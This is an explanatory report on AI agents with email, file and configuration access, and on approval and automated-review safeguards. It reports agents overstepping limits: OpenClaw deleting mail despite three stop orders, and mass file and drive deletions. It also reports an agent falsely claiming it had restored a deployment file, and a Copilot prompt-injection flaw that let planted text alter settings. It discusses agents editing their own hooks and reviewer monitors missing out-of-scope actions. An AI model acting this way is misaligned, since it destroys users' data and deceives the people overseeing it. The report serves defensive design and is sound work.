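In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, work on her email. Willison (2026) quotes her account. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on what she calls her "toy inbox", and SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that it had done so for weeks. On her real inbox, the agent began removing messages without waiting for her answer.

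A screenshot shows Yue trying to stop the agent by chat. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

Yue thinks that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that compaction dropped the instruction to wait. This is plausible, because compaction has removed instructions in other reported cases, but her posts don't include the full session record that could confirm it.

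When Yue later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The reply suggests that the agent hadn't lost the instruction, but doesn't prove it, because Yue's question mentioned the rule and so put it back in the model's input. Losing the original instruction also wouldn't explain why her stop orders failed, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run, but neither account establishes this.

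It is also unclear how much mail she lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives the number as "hundreds", but the OECD labels the text as AI-generated. The agent's comments refer to trashing messages, so Yue may have been able to restore them. Neither her posts nor the OECD entry mentions whether she did.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The task was to make suggestions, which requires only read permission. A credential limited to gmail.readonly would have blocked every attempt to remove a message, regardless of how compaction had affected the instructions. The successful trial gave little assurance about the real inbox, because a small mailbox may never trigger compaction.

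A chat message, like the stop orders that failed here, stops an agent only if the harness delivers it and the model obeys. Revoking the agent's access in the Google account's settings, which a user can do from a phone, would probably have ended the deletions without the agent's cooperation. Anyone connecting an agent to a mailbox should first find that setting.

### Limits on sending and deleting

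The safest way to let an agent write email is to have it save drafts that a person sends. Since Gmail has no permission for drafts alone, the MCP server or the harness must enforce this by offering a tool that saves drafts but none that sends them. The credential still allows sending, so the restriction fails if the agent finds the credential or an outsider exploits the server. Reviewing drafts also takes time, and some errors aren't visible in the text. A reviewer would have needed to know what Heifer International had answered to catch the false claim about it.

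If an agent has to send mail by itself, a recipient allowlist can restrict it to approved addresses. This suits a weekly report for ten colleagues, and it would have blocked the thank-you notes from AI Village's Gmail accounts. A support desk can't list its correspondents in advance, but it can let the agent reply only to people who wrote first, as AI Village does. That stops unsolicited mail but not leaks, because an attacker can also write first and receive stolen data in the reply. The allowlist should apply to copied recipients as well as the main address, and exclude large mailing lists.

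A cap limits how many people a mistake can reach before someone notices. It should count recipients, because one call to a mail tool may send many messages. The figures below are invented. Suppose the agent from the running example has to email the 40 test customers, but its search pattern again selects 412 addresses. The mail tool accepts up to 100 messages per call, each to one recipient, and an employee notices the mistake after 90 minutes.

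| Limit | Emails sent after 90 minutes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | Five calls cover the whole list |
| 10 calls per hour | 412 | Five calls stay within the limit, which would allow 1,000 emails per hour |
| 20 recipients per hour | 40 | The tool sends 20 at the start and 20 an hour later |
| 20 recipients per hour, with larger batches refused | 0 to 40 | The first batch of 100 fails, but the agent may split it into smaller ones |

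Refusing an oversized batch is better than sending its first 20 messages, because a person can then intervene before any email is sent. An hourly cap should come with a daily one, since an unattended agent limited to 20 recipients per hour could still write to 960 people over a weekend. A daily cap of 50 would limit it to 100.

The right cap depends on the agent's normal workload, and even a tight cap will miss a slow campaign. According to AI Digest's summary, Claude Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day of the kindness goal, when the agents were running for about four hours a day. At roughly six emails an hour, the hourly cap in the table would not have stopped it. A cap also can't prevent an agent from sending a confidential contract to the wrong person in a single message.

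A company can also give its agent a separate sending domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Mail providers judge incoming messages partly by the domain's history. If the company sends its invoices and password resets from a different domain, they are less likely to go to spam when recipients report the agent's messages. This mainly protects the sender, though recipients can also block the agent's domain without losing the company's other mail. The domain should identify who is responsible. AI Village's agents wrote from agentvillage.org, but their notes carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", so some people blamed Anthropic, which, as Willison points out, had no part in running the experiment.

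The most useful limit on deletion is to let the agent move messages to the trash but not erase them. Muhammad, an engineer at the email-software company Nylas, explains that one call to Gmail can permanently delete up to 1,000 messages, without the 30-day recovery period that trashed messages get. Gmail rejects the call unless the agent has full access, the last permission in the Gmail table. Google advises developers to request full access only if their program must delete mail immediately and permanently, which an agent that tidies an inbox does not need to do.

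Archiving is milder still, because it removes messages from the inbox but keeps them in the mailbox. When AI Village asked for an empty inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. This was a poor way to sort mail, but the mailbox's owner could still search for any message. An agent with permission to delete emails permanently could have emptied the inbox that way instead.

### What current assistants may send without approval

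By late 2026, several widely used assistants could send mail from a user's account. Most asked for confirmation by default, but users could often turn this off.

Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards a Gmail message, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In Auto mode, however, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that this check "can miss risky actions". On team and enterprise plans, owners decide whether members can turn off the approval prompt for such actions. Claude can trash or archive mail but can't permanently delete it, Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reported in September 2026.

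Whether ChatGPT asks before sending an email depends on the permission level the user chooses. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, so ChatGPT may still ask or refuse under the setting that allows only low-risk actions. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer it as a standard account-wide setting, but may offer it for a single app or connected account, which could be the user's mailbox.

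Microsoft's Copilot Cowork shows a preview of an email and asks for approval before sending it. The user can choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. Microsoft states that Cowork never takes a sensitive action without explicit consent, which is true only if choosing "Don't ask again" counts as consent to later emails the user hasn't seen.

Google designed its agent Gemini Spark to ask before sending communications, but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that Spark's safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. Spark can also run scheduled tasks, and a user who is offline when one runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, much as Yue could not use a phone to stop her agent. Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

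More people can also now use such agents. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* advertises a free service that can draft replies and send emails on instruction, available to adults in six countries, including the United States and India. The page doesn't mention approval before sending, so a new user should test for it with a message to their own address before letting the agent write to anyone else.

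## Letting an agent write files and change configuration

An agent can do serious damage without access to email or a database, because nearly every coding agent can write files, usually with all the permissions of the person who started it. If people lose source code, documents or photographs, they can restore them from a recent backup. Configuration files hold the settings that programs load when they start, so one wrong line can stop a service or expand the agent's own permissions, even if every other file is intact.

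### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent completed most of its repair jobs successfully but deleted the files during one that involved rebuilding a test environment.

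Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives a fuller account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk. In simplified form, with invented names, the layout was something like this:

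```
mirror\
    readme.txt                       an ordinary file in the old copy
    prices\   ->   project\prices\   a junction to the live project
```

A script that deletes `mirror` can either remove the `prices` junction, which leaves the live folder untouched, or open the junction as if it were a folder and delete the files behind it. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place and deleted the files they pointed to.

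The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy, so about 87% lay outside the folder that the agent meant to remove. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. It had finished by the time the agent admitted its mistake, in the words that became Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *'I broke something'*.

The developer is the only source for all of this. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post is gone, and Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is believable, though. yurukusa, who publishes a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists another GitHub report in which the agent followed a junction from a project subfolder to the user's home folder and deleted the entire user directory.

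A careful reviewer would probably have approved the delete command, because it mentioned only the mirror. Counting the files first would have helped only if the counting program followed junctions, as the script did. Such a program would have found 55,550 files, while one that stayed inside the mirror would have found the expected 7,332. A safer script works out the real location of each path before deleting anything and stops if that location is outside the intended folder.

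The deletion also hit the project's `.git` folder, which holds the local history of its files, and the developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server. Git makes it easy to undo a bad edit, but not after that history is deleted. Relying on permissions alone would have been awkward because the agent needed write access to repair the live project. With an up-to-date remote copy that the agent couldn't delete, the incident would have been a short interruption.

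### Other deletions that went too far

A reader can't spot a junction in a command's text, but many other deletions go wrong through a mistake that a reader could spot. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a command that listed three project folders and then, by mistake, the user's home folder. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user blames broken quotation marks. The command was meant to delete one plug-in folder, but the deletion started at the root of the drive and also removed games and other files.

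Mistakes inside scripts are harder to see. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that loss to a "variable collision", in which two parts of a script use the same name for different values, so a command meant for a temporary folder receives the path of a real one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another case, in which the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup. A person approving such a script sees a harmless name like `backup_folder`, but not the location it will refer to. The check therefore has to run inside the script, after each name has been replaced by an actual path.

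The way someone has organized their computer can add to the damage. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a user who had moved Downloads, Documents and other personal folders to the D: drive to save space, and then told Codex to move a project there for the same reason. The user lost about 240 gigabytes. An agent can't tell from a drive letter that the drive holds personal files.

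Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a whole drive after a routine request. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* dates the event to 27 November 2025, and press reports followed in December. The developer was troubleshooting an app and needed to restart its server, which Windows Central says required clearing the cache first. A cache holds temporary files that a program can recreate, so the request carried little risk. But the agent was running in "Turbo mode", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, and it issued a command against the root of the D: drive without checking with the developer. Google said it was investigating.

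The developer could not retrieve the files from the Recycle Bin, and recovery software failed on images, video and other media. Fudzilla (2025) quotes the agent's explanation that the command's "quiet" option had bypassed the bin. That explanation is wrong, because the option only suppresses a request for confirmation, and this Windows command skips the bin with or without it. Users therefore can't count on the Recycle Bin to undo an agent's mistakes. The title of another user's report, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, describes much the same event in a product not made by Google.

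People who don't write software face the same risk once they give an agent access to their files. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a case in which the investor Nick Davidov used Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He gave explicit permission for temporary Office files only, but the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Davidov's limit was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the photos.

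The loss of a season of a Swedish television show, mentioned earlier, probably didn't involve an agent. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet cited anonymous sources who claimed that an agent had deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* spread the story in English. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI, as *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day.

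Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found that human error was the cause and AI was not involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Some caution is warranted because TV4 investigated its own programme, but a named executive and a completed inquiry are better evidence than anonymous sources. The incident is therefore little evidence of how agents behave. It still shows the risk of giving anyone write access to the only finished copy of something, since an agent with the same permissions could have destroyed it just as easily.

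### Why configuration needs stricter treatment

In the running example, a single setting might determine which database the company's MCP server uses. Changing it from `customers_test` to `customers` would send every later tool call to the production database. The agent could then delete real customer records even while following its instructions exactly.

A change that small is easy to miss among hundreds of lines of new code. It can also be hard to reverse, because developers often keep configuration files out of version control to avoid sharing the passwords and tokens inside them. If an agent overwrites such a file, there may be no earlier version to restore.

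A configuration error is harder to trace when the failure comes long after the edit. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so a service can run for days on the old settings after an agent has broken the file. When a colleague restarts the service the following week, it fails, and they have to search a week of changes for the cause. By then the agent's session is long over, and the agent may well have reported success.

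Some configuration files also govern the agent. They may list the commands it can run without approval, the MCP servers it connects to or the project's rules. An agent that can write to these files can change its own restrictions, either by mistake or because it follows a planted instruction.

Dubey (2026), in *Claude Code Git*, draws on the experience of an agency that maintains more than 100 WordPress plugins and themes. He recommends moving rules out of prompts and into hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically. A hook is much more dependable than an instruction because it runs "whether or not the model remembers the request". But the harness finds its hooks through a settings file, and an agent that can edit that file may be able to turn them off. For example, yurukusa's add-on installs eight safety hooks through a file in the user's home folder, which an agent with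 the user's full rights may be able to edit.

Harnesses differ in how much they protect by default. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses' policies for their built-in file-writing tools.

| Harness | Writing inside the project | Writing outside the project | Rules that users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks first | Asks first | By path or tool |
| Codex CLI | Allowed | Refused | None |
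| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks first | By path or tool |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | Refused | By tool |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | A "best-effort" blocklist |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks first | Refused | None |

A project folder usually contains settings as well as code, so a harness that allows all writes there lets the agent change both. Treating them differently requires rules for particular paths, which only Claude Code and OpenCode fully supported. Even those rules don't apply when the agent changes a file by running a command instead of using the harness's file tools. The table therefore indicates how often a user will see an approval prompt, but it doesn't reliably show which files the agent can't change.

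### A deployment file changed against orders

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a September 2025 incident in which a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The developer told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed `wrangler.toml`, the file that holds the deployment settings, anyway, which kept the system from starting.

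When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have restored the file and reported that a comparison with the earlier version showed no differences, but the changes were still there. A false report like this can waste more time than the original error, because a developer who believes it will rule out the real cause and look for another. The developer can avoid this by running the comparison personally, which takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account.

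The agent also added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking whether it worked on Cloudflare's platform. This crashed the production system and forced an emergency rollback. The developer reported losing several hours in all. Adding the library arguably complied with the order, since it was new code, so following the order perfectly would not have prevented the crash. Running the changes in a test environment first could have caught both faults before customers noticed them.

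### Lost settings and tokens

An agent can also destroy the configuration that connects it to its own tools. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent corrupted the settings file while installing an MCP server. It then deleted the file, which removed the configuration and tokens for every other server. The user of another agent, Antigravity, lists MCP server configurations among the losses in *CRITICAL BUG*, a report to Google about a wiped C: drive.

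One missing comma can make a settings file of this kind unreadable, so a failed edit may disable ten servers when the task concerned only one. To replace the file, the owner often has to issue a new token for each server, because many services display a token only once, when it is created. Someone replacing ten tokens in a hurry may well choose broader permissions than the old ones had.

A few precautions prevent most of this damage. The tool that installs a server should add one entry to the settings file instead of rewriting the whole file. It should save the new version under a temporary name, check that the program can read it and only then replace the original. Tokens are safer in a separate credential store, with the settings file referring to them by name. The owner can then rebuild a lost settings file without issuing new tokens, and an agent that reads the file doesn't see the tokens.

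### Copilot and the editor's settings

The most serious configuration changes remove a protection. In August 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Visual Studio and GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describes a command injection, in which text from an attacker becomes part of a command. According to the entry, an attacker could run code on the user's computer, and the flaw has a high severity rating of 7.8 out of 10.

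The file involved was an editor's settings file inside the project. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, Copilot could modify project files without the user's approval, and an attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in source code. Wiz calls the flaw "critical", but the official rating is one level lower. The score reflects an attack that requires no account on the victim's machine but some action by the user.

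Confining Copilot to the project folder would not have closed this gap, because the sensitive file was in that folder. A coding assistant has to write to the project to be useful, and if the editor loads its settings from the same folder, the assistant can change how the editor behaves. Write permissions therefore have to depend on the kind of file as well as the folder.

Microsoft fixed the flaw with an update. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 as vulnerable from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2025-53773 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, states that customers had to act to resolve the flaw, so an organisation with old installations can't assume it has the fix.

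Another flaw followed in November. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) attributes it to improper validation of the AI's output, which let an attacker with some existing access bypass a security feature. The entry doesn't identify the files involved, so it isn't clear whether settings were involved. It suggests, though, that securing one file isn't enough if the editor still accepts the model's output without proper checks.

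A command that an agent runs can make hostile changes to settings, even if the agent never edits them itself. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project containing a malicious package. The build runs the package's script, which reads the user's private login key and alters the configuration that loads whenever the user opens a terminal. An approval prompt would show an ordinary build command, and neither the user nor the agent would learn what the script had done.

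Attackers can also tamper with the assistant's software. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a compromised release of the extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, as a near miss. Rules in a project's instruction file offer little protection against altered software, which may not load them. Limits that the operating system enforces would still apply.

### Setting up file access

The person who grants file access makes several choices, first to limit what the agent can reach and then to catch mistakes in the changes it is allowed to make.

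The agent first needs a working folder that contains nothing irreplaceable. For a programmer, this can be a fresh copy of the repository, with every important commit also on a server where the agent can't delete anything. For someone like Davidov, it can be a copy of the files that need sorting, without the photographs. The owner should check the folder for junctions and other links that lead out of it. A folder that synchronises with a cloud service is a poor choice because the service may repeat a deletion online and on the owner's other devices.

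Extra copies also carry risks. Dubey reports that a mistake with a worktree, an additional working copy attached to the same git repository, took down one of the agency's sites. Experimenting in a copy is safe only if no live service runs from it.

Something also has to enforce the folder's boundary, such as a separate account on the computer with no rights to anyone's personal files, or a container, which is an isolated environment where programs can use only the folders its owner supplies. Either would probably have protected the D: drive in the Antigravity case, because the agent's command would have failed on everything outside the project. Some agents have built-in sandboxes that can provide similar protection, but Antipov points out that Claude Code's does not support Windows without WSL2, a component for running Linux programs.

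The agent needs to read some settings, such as a database's address, but not change them. The container's owner can make the folder that holds them available inside the container as a read-only mount. Any attempt by the agent to alter or delete the files then fails, whichever command or tool it uses. Unlike a filter, this doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command.

Read-only mounts may stop programs that save their own preferences from working properly, and the owner then has to give those programs a separate place to write. The mounts also don't hide files, so an agent can still read a token and send it elsewhere. An agent with administrator rights on the computer that runs the container may be able to change the mount.

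The agent's configuration should belong to a different account, including its permission rules, hooks, list of MCP servers and any editor settings that affect what the agent can do. The agent's account can have permission to read these settings, but only an administrator should be able to change them.

Protecting a file from changes also requires protecting the folder that contains it. On Linux and macOS, the right to delete or replace a file normally depends on the folder's permissions. An agent that can't edit a protected file may therefore still be able to delete it and create another with the same name.

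Settings files inside the project are the hardest to protect, as the Copilot flaw showed. Where the harness allows it, an administrator can keep the controlling settings outside the project and give them priority over anything inside it. Otherwise, the administrator can mount just the subfolder that holds the settings as read-only. A developer who wants to add a tool then has to switch accounts or ask a colleague. That inconvenience seems reasonable for settings that control which commands run without approval, because people should rarely need to change them in the middle of a task.

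When a task requires changes to live settings, the agent can propose them as a commit (a recorded set of edits), which a person can review before a separate deployment system applies it. The agent then needs no credential for the live service. The repository should block direct changes to the version that the deployment system uses, because otherwise the agent may ignore the instruction to wait for review.

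Reviewers should read the version-control diff instead of the agent's summary. In the Cloudflare case, the diff would have listed `wrangler.toml` among the changed files, whatever the agent claimed. Settings changes should also have their own commit, because a reviewer who would notice one altered line by itself may miss it among 600 lines of code. Dubey recommends naming each file when committing, which makes it less likely that a stray edit is included with the intended one.

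Review works only if the settings are in version control, and teams usually leave them out because they contain secrets. A team can instead commit the file with placeholders and have the deployment system fill in the passwords. Reviewers also need to know what the settings refer to. Someone who doesn't know that `customers` is the production database won't see anything wrong with changing `customers_test` to `customers`.

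The last choice is to test the new settings automatically. The deployment system can load them in a test environment, start the service, send it a few typical requests, and restore the previous settings if any step fails. Checking only that the service starts is not enough, because it may start normally and crash only when a customer uses the part that the agent changed.

The check should run straight after the change, even if the live service isn't due for a restart. Otherwise the fault may go unnoticed until a power cut or routine update restarts the service, when the people on duty may know nothing about the agent's work.

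A weakened security setting will pass all of these tests, because the service runs just as well without the protection. Before each session, the harness or an administrator's script can compare the files that control the agent with approved copies and block the session if they differ. The approved copies have to be stored somewhere the agent can't write.

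## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An agent with restricted folders and credentials can still do harm with the permissions it has left. The harness can check each action before it runs, but someone has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Requiring approval for more actions can catch more mistakes, until people get so many requests that they click "allow" without reading them.

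### What a harness can check before a write

Harnesses combine four guardrails. The first is a set of rules for built-in tools, such as a rule that the file editor may write only inside the project. The harness runs these tools itself, so it can check which file each call would change. The second is a filter for shell commands, which can start almost any program on the computer. The filter compares a command's text with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks a person. The third is a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files and network connections a command can use. The fourth is an approval prompt, which leaves the decision to a person.

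Written instructions don't count as a guardrail because, as Anthropic points out in its documentation, they don't change what Claude Code allows.

The previous section compared six harnesses' rules for built-in file tools. Zhong and colleagues also compared their default filters and sandboxes.

| Harness | Default filter rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Optional |
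| Codex CLI | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | Optional |

"Fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The number of rules is a poor measure of protection because a rule can either allow or block a command.

Claude Code's defaults have changed since that comparison. It used to ask before writing to a project, but now does so only in Manual mode. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and most interactive sessions in recent versions start in it, according to its documentation. In auto mode, Claude Code makes most edits inside the project without asking, and a second model reviews shell commands and other riskier actions.

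According to OpenAI, Codex can by default edit files in the current workspace but has no network access, and it asks the user for approval before going beyond those limits. Users can instead have an automated reviewer handle these requests or give Codex full access. An update can change the defaults, so it is worth checking the mode at the start of a session.

### How the guardrails failed

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports. Of these, 147 involved a guardrail that failed, 130 a policy too rigid for the task and 105 a problem with user review, with some reports counted in more than one category.

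In the most common guardrail failure (77 reports), rules for built-in tools didn't apply to the shell. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox addresses this by covering both commands and built-in file operations.

Filters failed in 52 reports. A filter checks a command's text, but the damage depends on what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and recompile a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, which might be only the build folder in one project and the source code and its version history in another. The filter receives the same text in both cases. Different commands can also have the same result, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete.

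Sandboxes were a poor fit in 41 reports. They blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files the agent is allowed to change.

Rigid policies cause trouble because people set them before they know what a task will need. One Cursor user turned off delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user needed to allow only the duplicate deletions, but could only block all deletions or allow them all.

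In 80 of the reports involving user review, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. Many people turn off approval, so the higher count doesn't establish that doing so is the greater danger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

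### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

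The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, we would expect approval fatigue to cause a decline within sessions, and low stakes alone don't easily explain it.

Fatigue makes both frequent and rare approval prompts risky. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session, including two irreversible mistakes. In the illustrative figures below, the 5% and 17% come from the experiment, and the 50% is invented.

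| When the harness asks | Prompts | Share of mistakes the person catches | Irreversible mistakes that run, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Before every action | 300 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Before the 10 riskiest actions | 10 | 17% | 1.7 |
| Before the same 10, with the effect shown | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |

Answering 300 prompts at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes and prevents almost no damage. Cutting the number of prompts to ten saves most of that time, but on these assumptions it improves safety only slightly unless the prompts also become more informative. People seem to look harder at some requests. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, though they may reject many because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

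### Fewer prompts, fixed permissions or one final review

One option is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or affect the outside world. The person then makes a few decisions that deserve attention, and the agent does routine work without interruption. But these actions are hard to recognise in advance. The agent that erased a Supabase database was running a comparison, which doesn't look irreversible. A rule based on the credential would have required approval, because the command used the live database's address.

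Another option is to set the permissions in advance and never ask for approval. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode denies any call that would otherwise need a prompt, unless the user's rules or add-ons approve it. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines and restricted environments, where nobody may be available to answer. This avoids approval fatigue, and an agent can't get around a fixed rule by arguing. Fixed permissions work well for a nightly report that always needs the same three tables, but less well for open-ended work, because users who keep running into refusals tend to loosen the rules.

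Turning off approval prompts is safe only if the agent's permissions are narrow. Codex has a setting that turns them off, and OpenAI defines full access as that setting combined with no sandbox. Depending on the sandbox, the same setting can therefore leave an agent unable to do anything dangerous or with nothing to stop it.

A harness can also hold all changes for one review at the end, so the person judges the actual result instead of guessing what each command will do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user decisions than ordinary prompts and matched the usual success rate of 99%. But a file system can't hold back an email or make an agent forget a password it has read, so theirs still prompts the user before sensitive reads. People could also skim a final review that covers hundreds of changes.

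### Letting a second model decide

A second model can review each risky action in place of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for OpenAI's version of this approach. The main agent is under pressure to finish its task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

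In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Anthropic reports that its own reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, Anthropic's reviewer would miss an average of 0.3 of the two mistakes in the 300-action session and wrongly block about one other action. Those rates are much better than a tired person's, but 52 cases are too few to establish the miss rate precisely.

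In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared version history.

Independent tests on ambiguous requests produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, many of them vague about which items the user meant. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%). Of these, 51 never reached the reviewer because they were file edits inside the project, which the harness allowed automatically. The reviewer approved the other 64.

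For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other harnesses. During the original runs, the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions with and without a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch.

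| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original requests left out information that the reviewers needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. A human reviewer with the same information could have made the same mistake. The high miss rates therefore reflect unstated limits as well as poor judgement.

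Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. For the test customers, the employee could write "delete only accounts with a test flag, and only in the test environment". But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so each one stated every limit. Real users will forget some limits, and the study didn't test sentences that left some out.

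Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because it classed the effect as small or reversible. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code can't read tool results, so they may be unable to identify the owner of a job that a command refers to only by number. Anthropic withholds those results to keep planted instructions away from the reviewer, and accepts that the reviewer will sometimes lack facts about the target.

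The 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is compatible with the poor results on ambiguous tasks. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while the ambiguous tasks tested whether a reviewer could tell one person's files from another's. Acting on the wrong target was the leading cause of real harm in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, so automated review may be weakest where users most need it.

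A reviewer can judge a command with hidden effects better when it is shown those effects. The system built by Wu and colleagues runs each command in an isolated container, reports the changes to a second model, which acts as the reviewer, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer objects. They tested it on 102 tasks with harmful code hidden in a tool, and on 102 otherwise identical tasks with harmless code. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous ones. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous ones.

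In one of the dangerous tasks, a user asked for a database migration (a change to the database's structure), but the migration command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. This method works for files and local databases, but restoring a container can't unsend a message.

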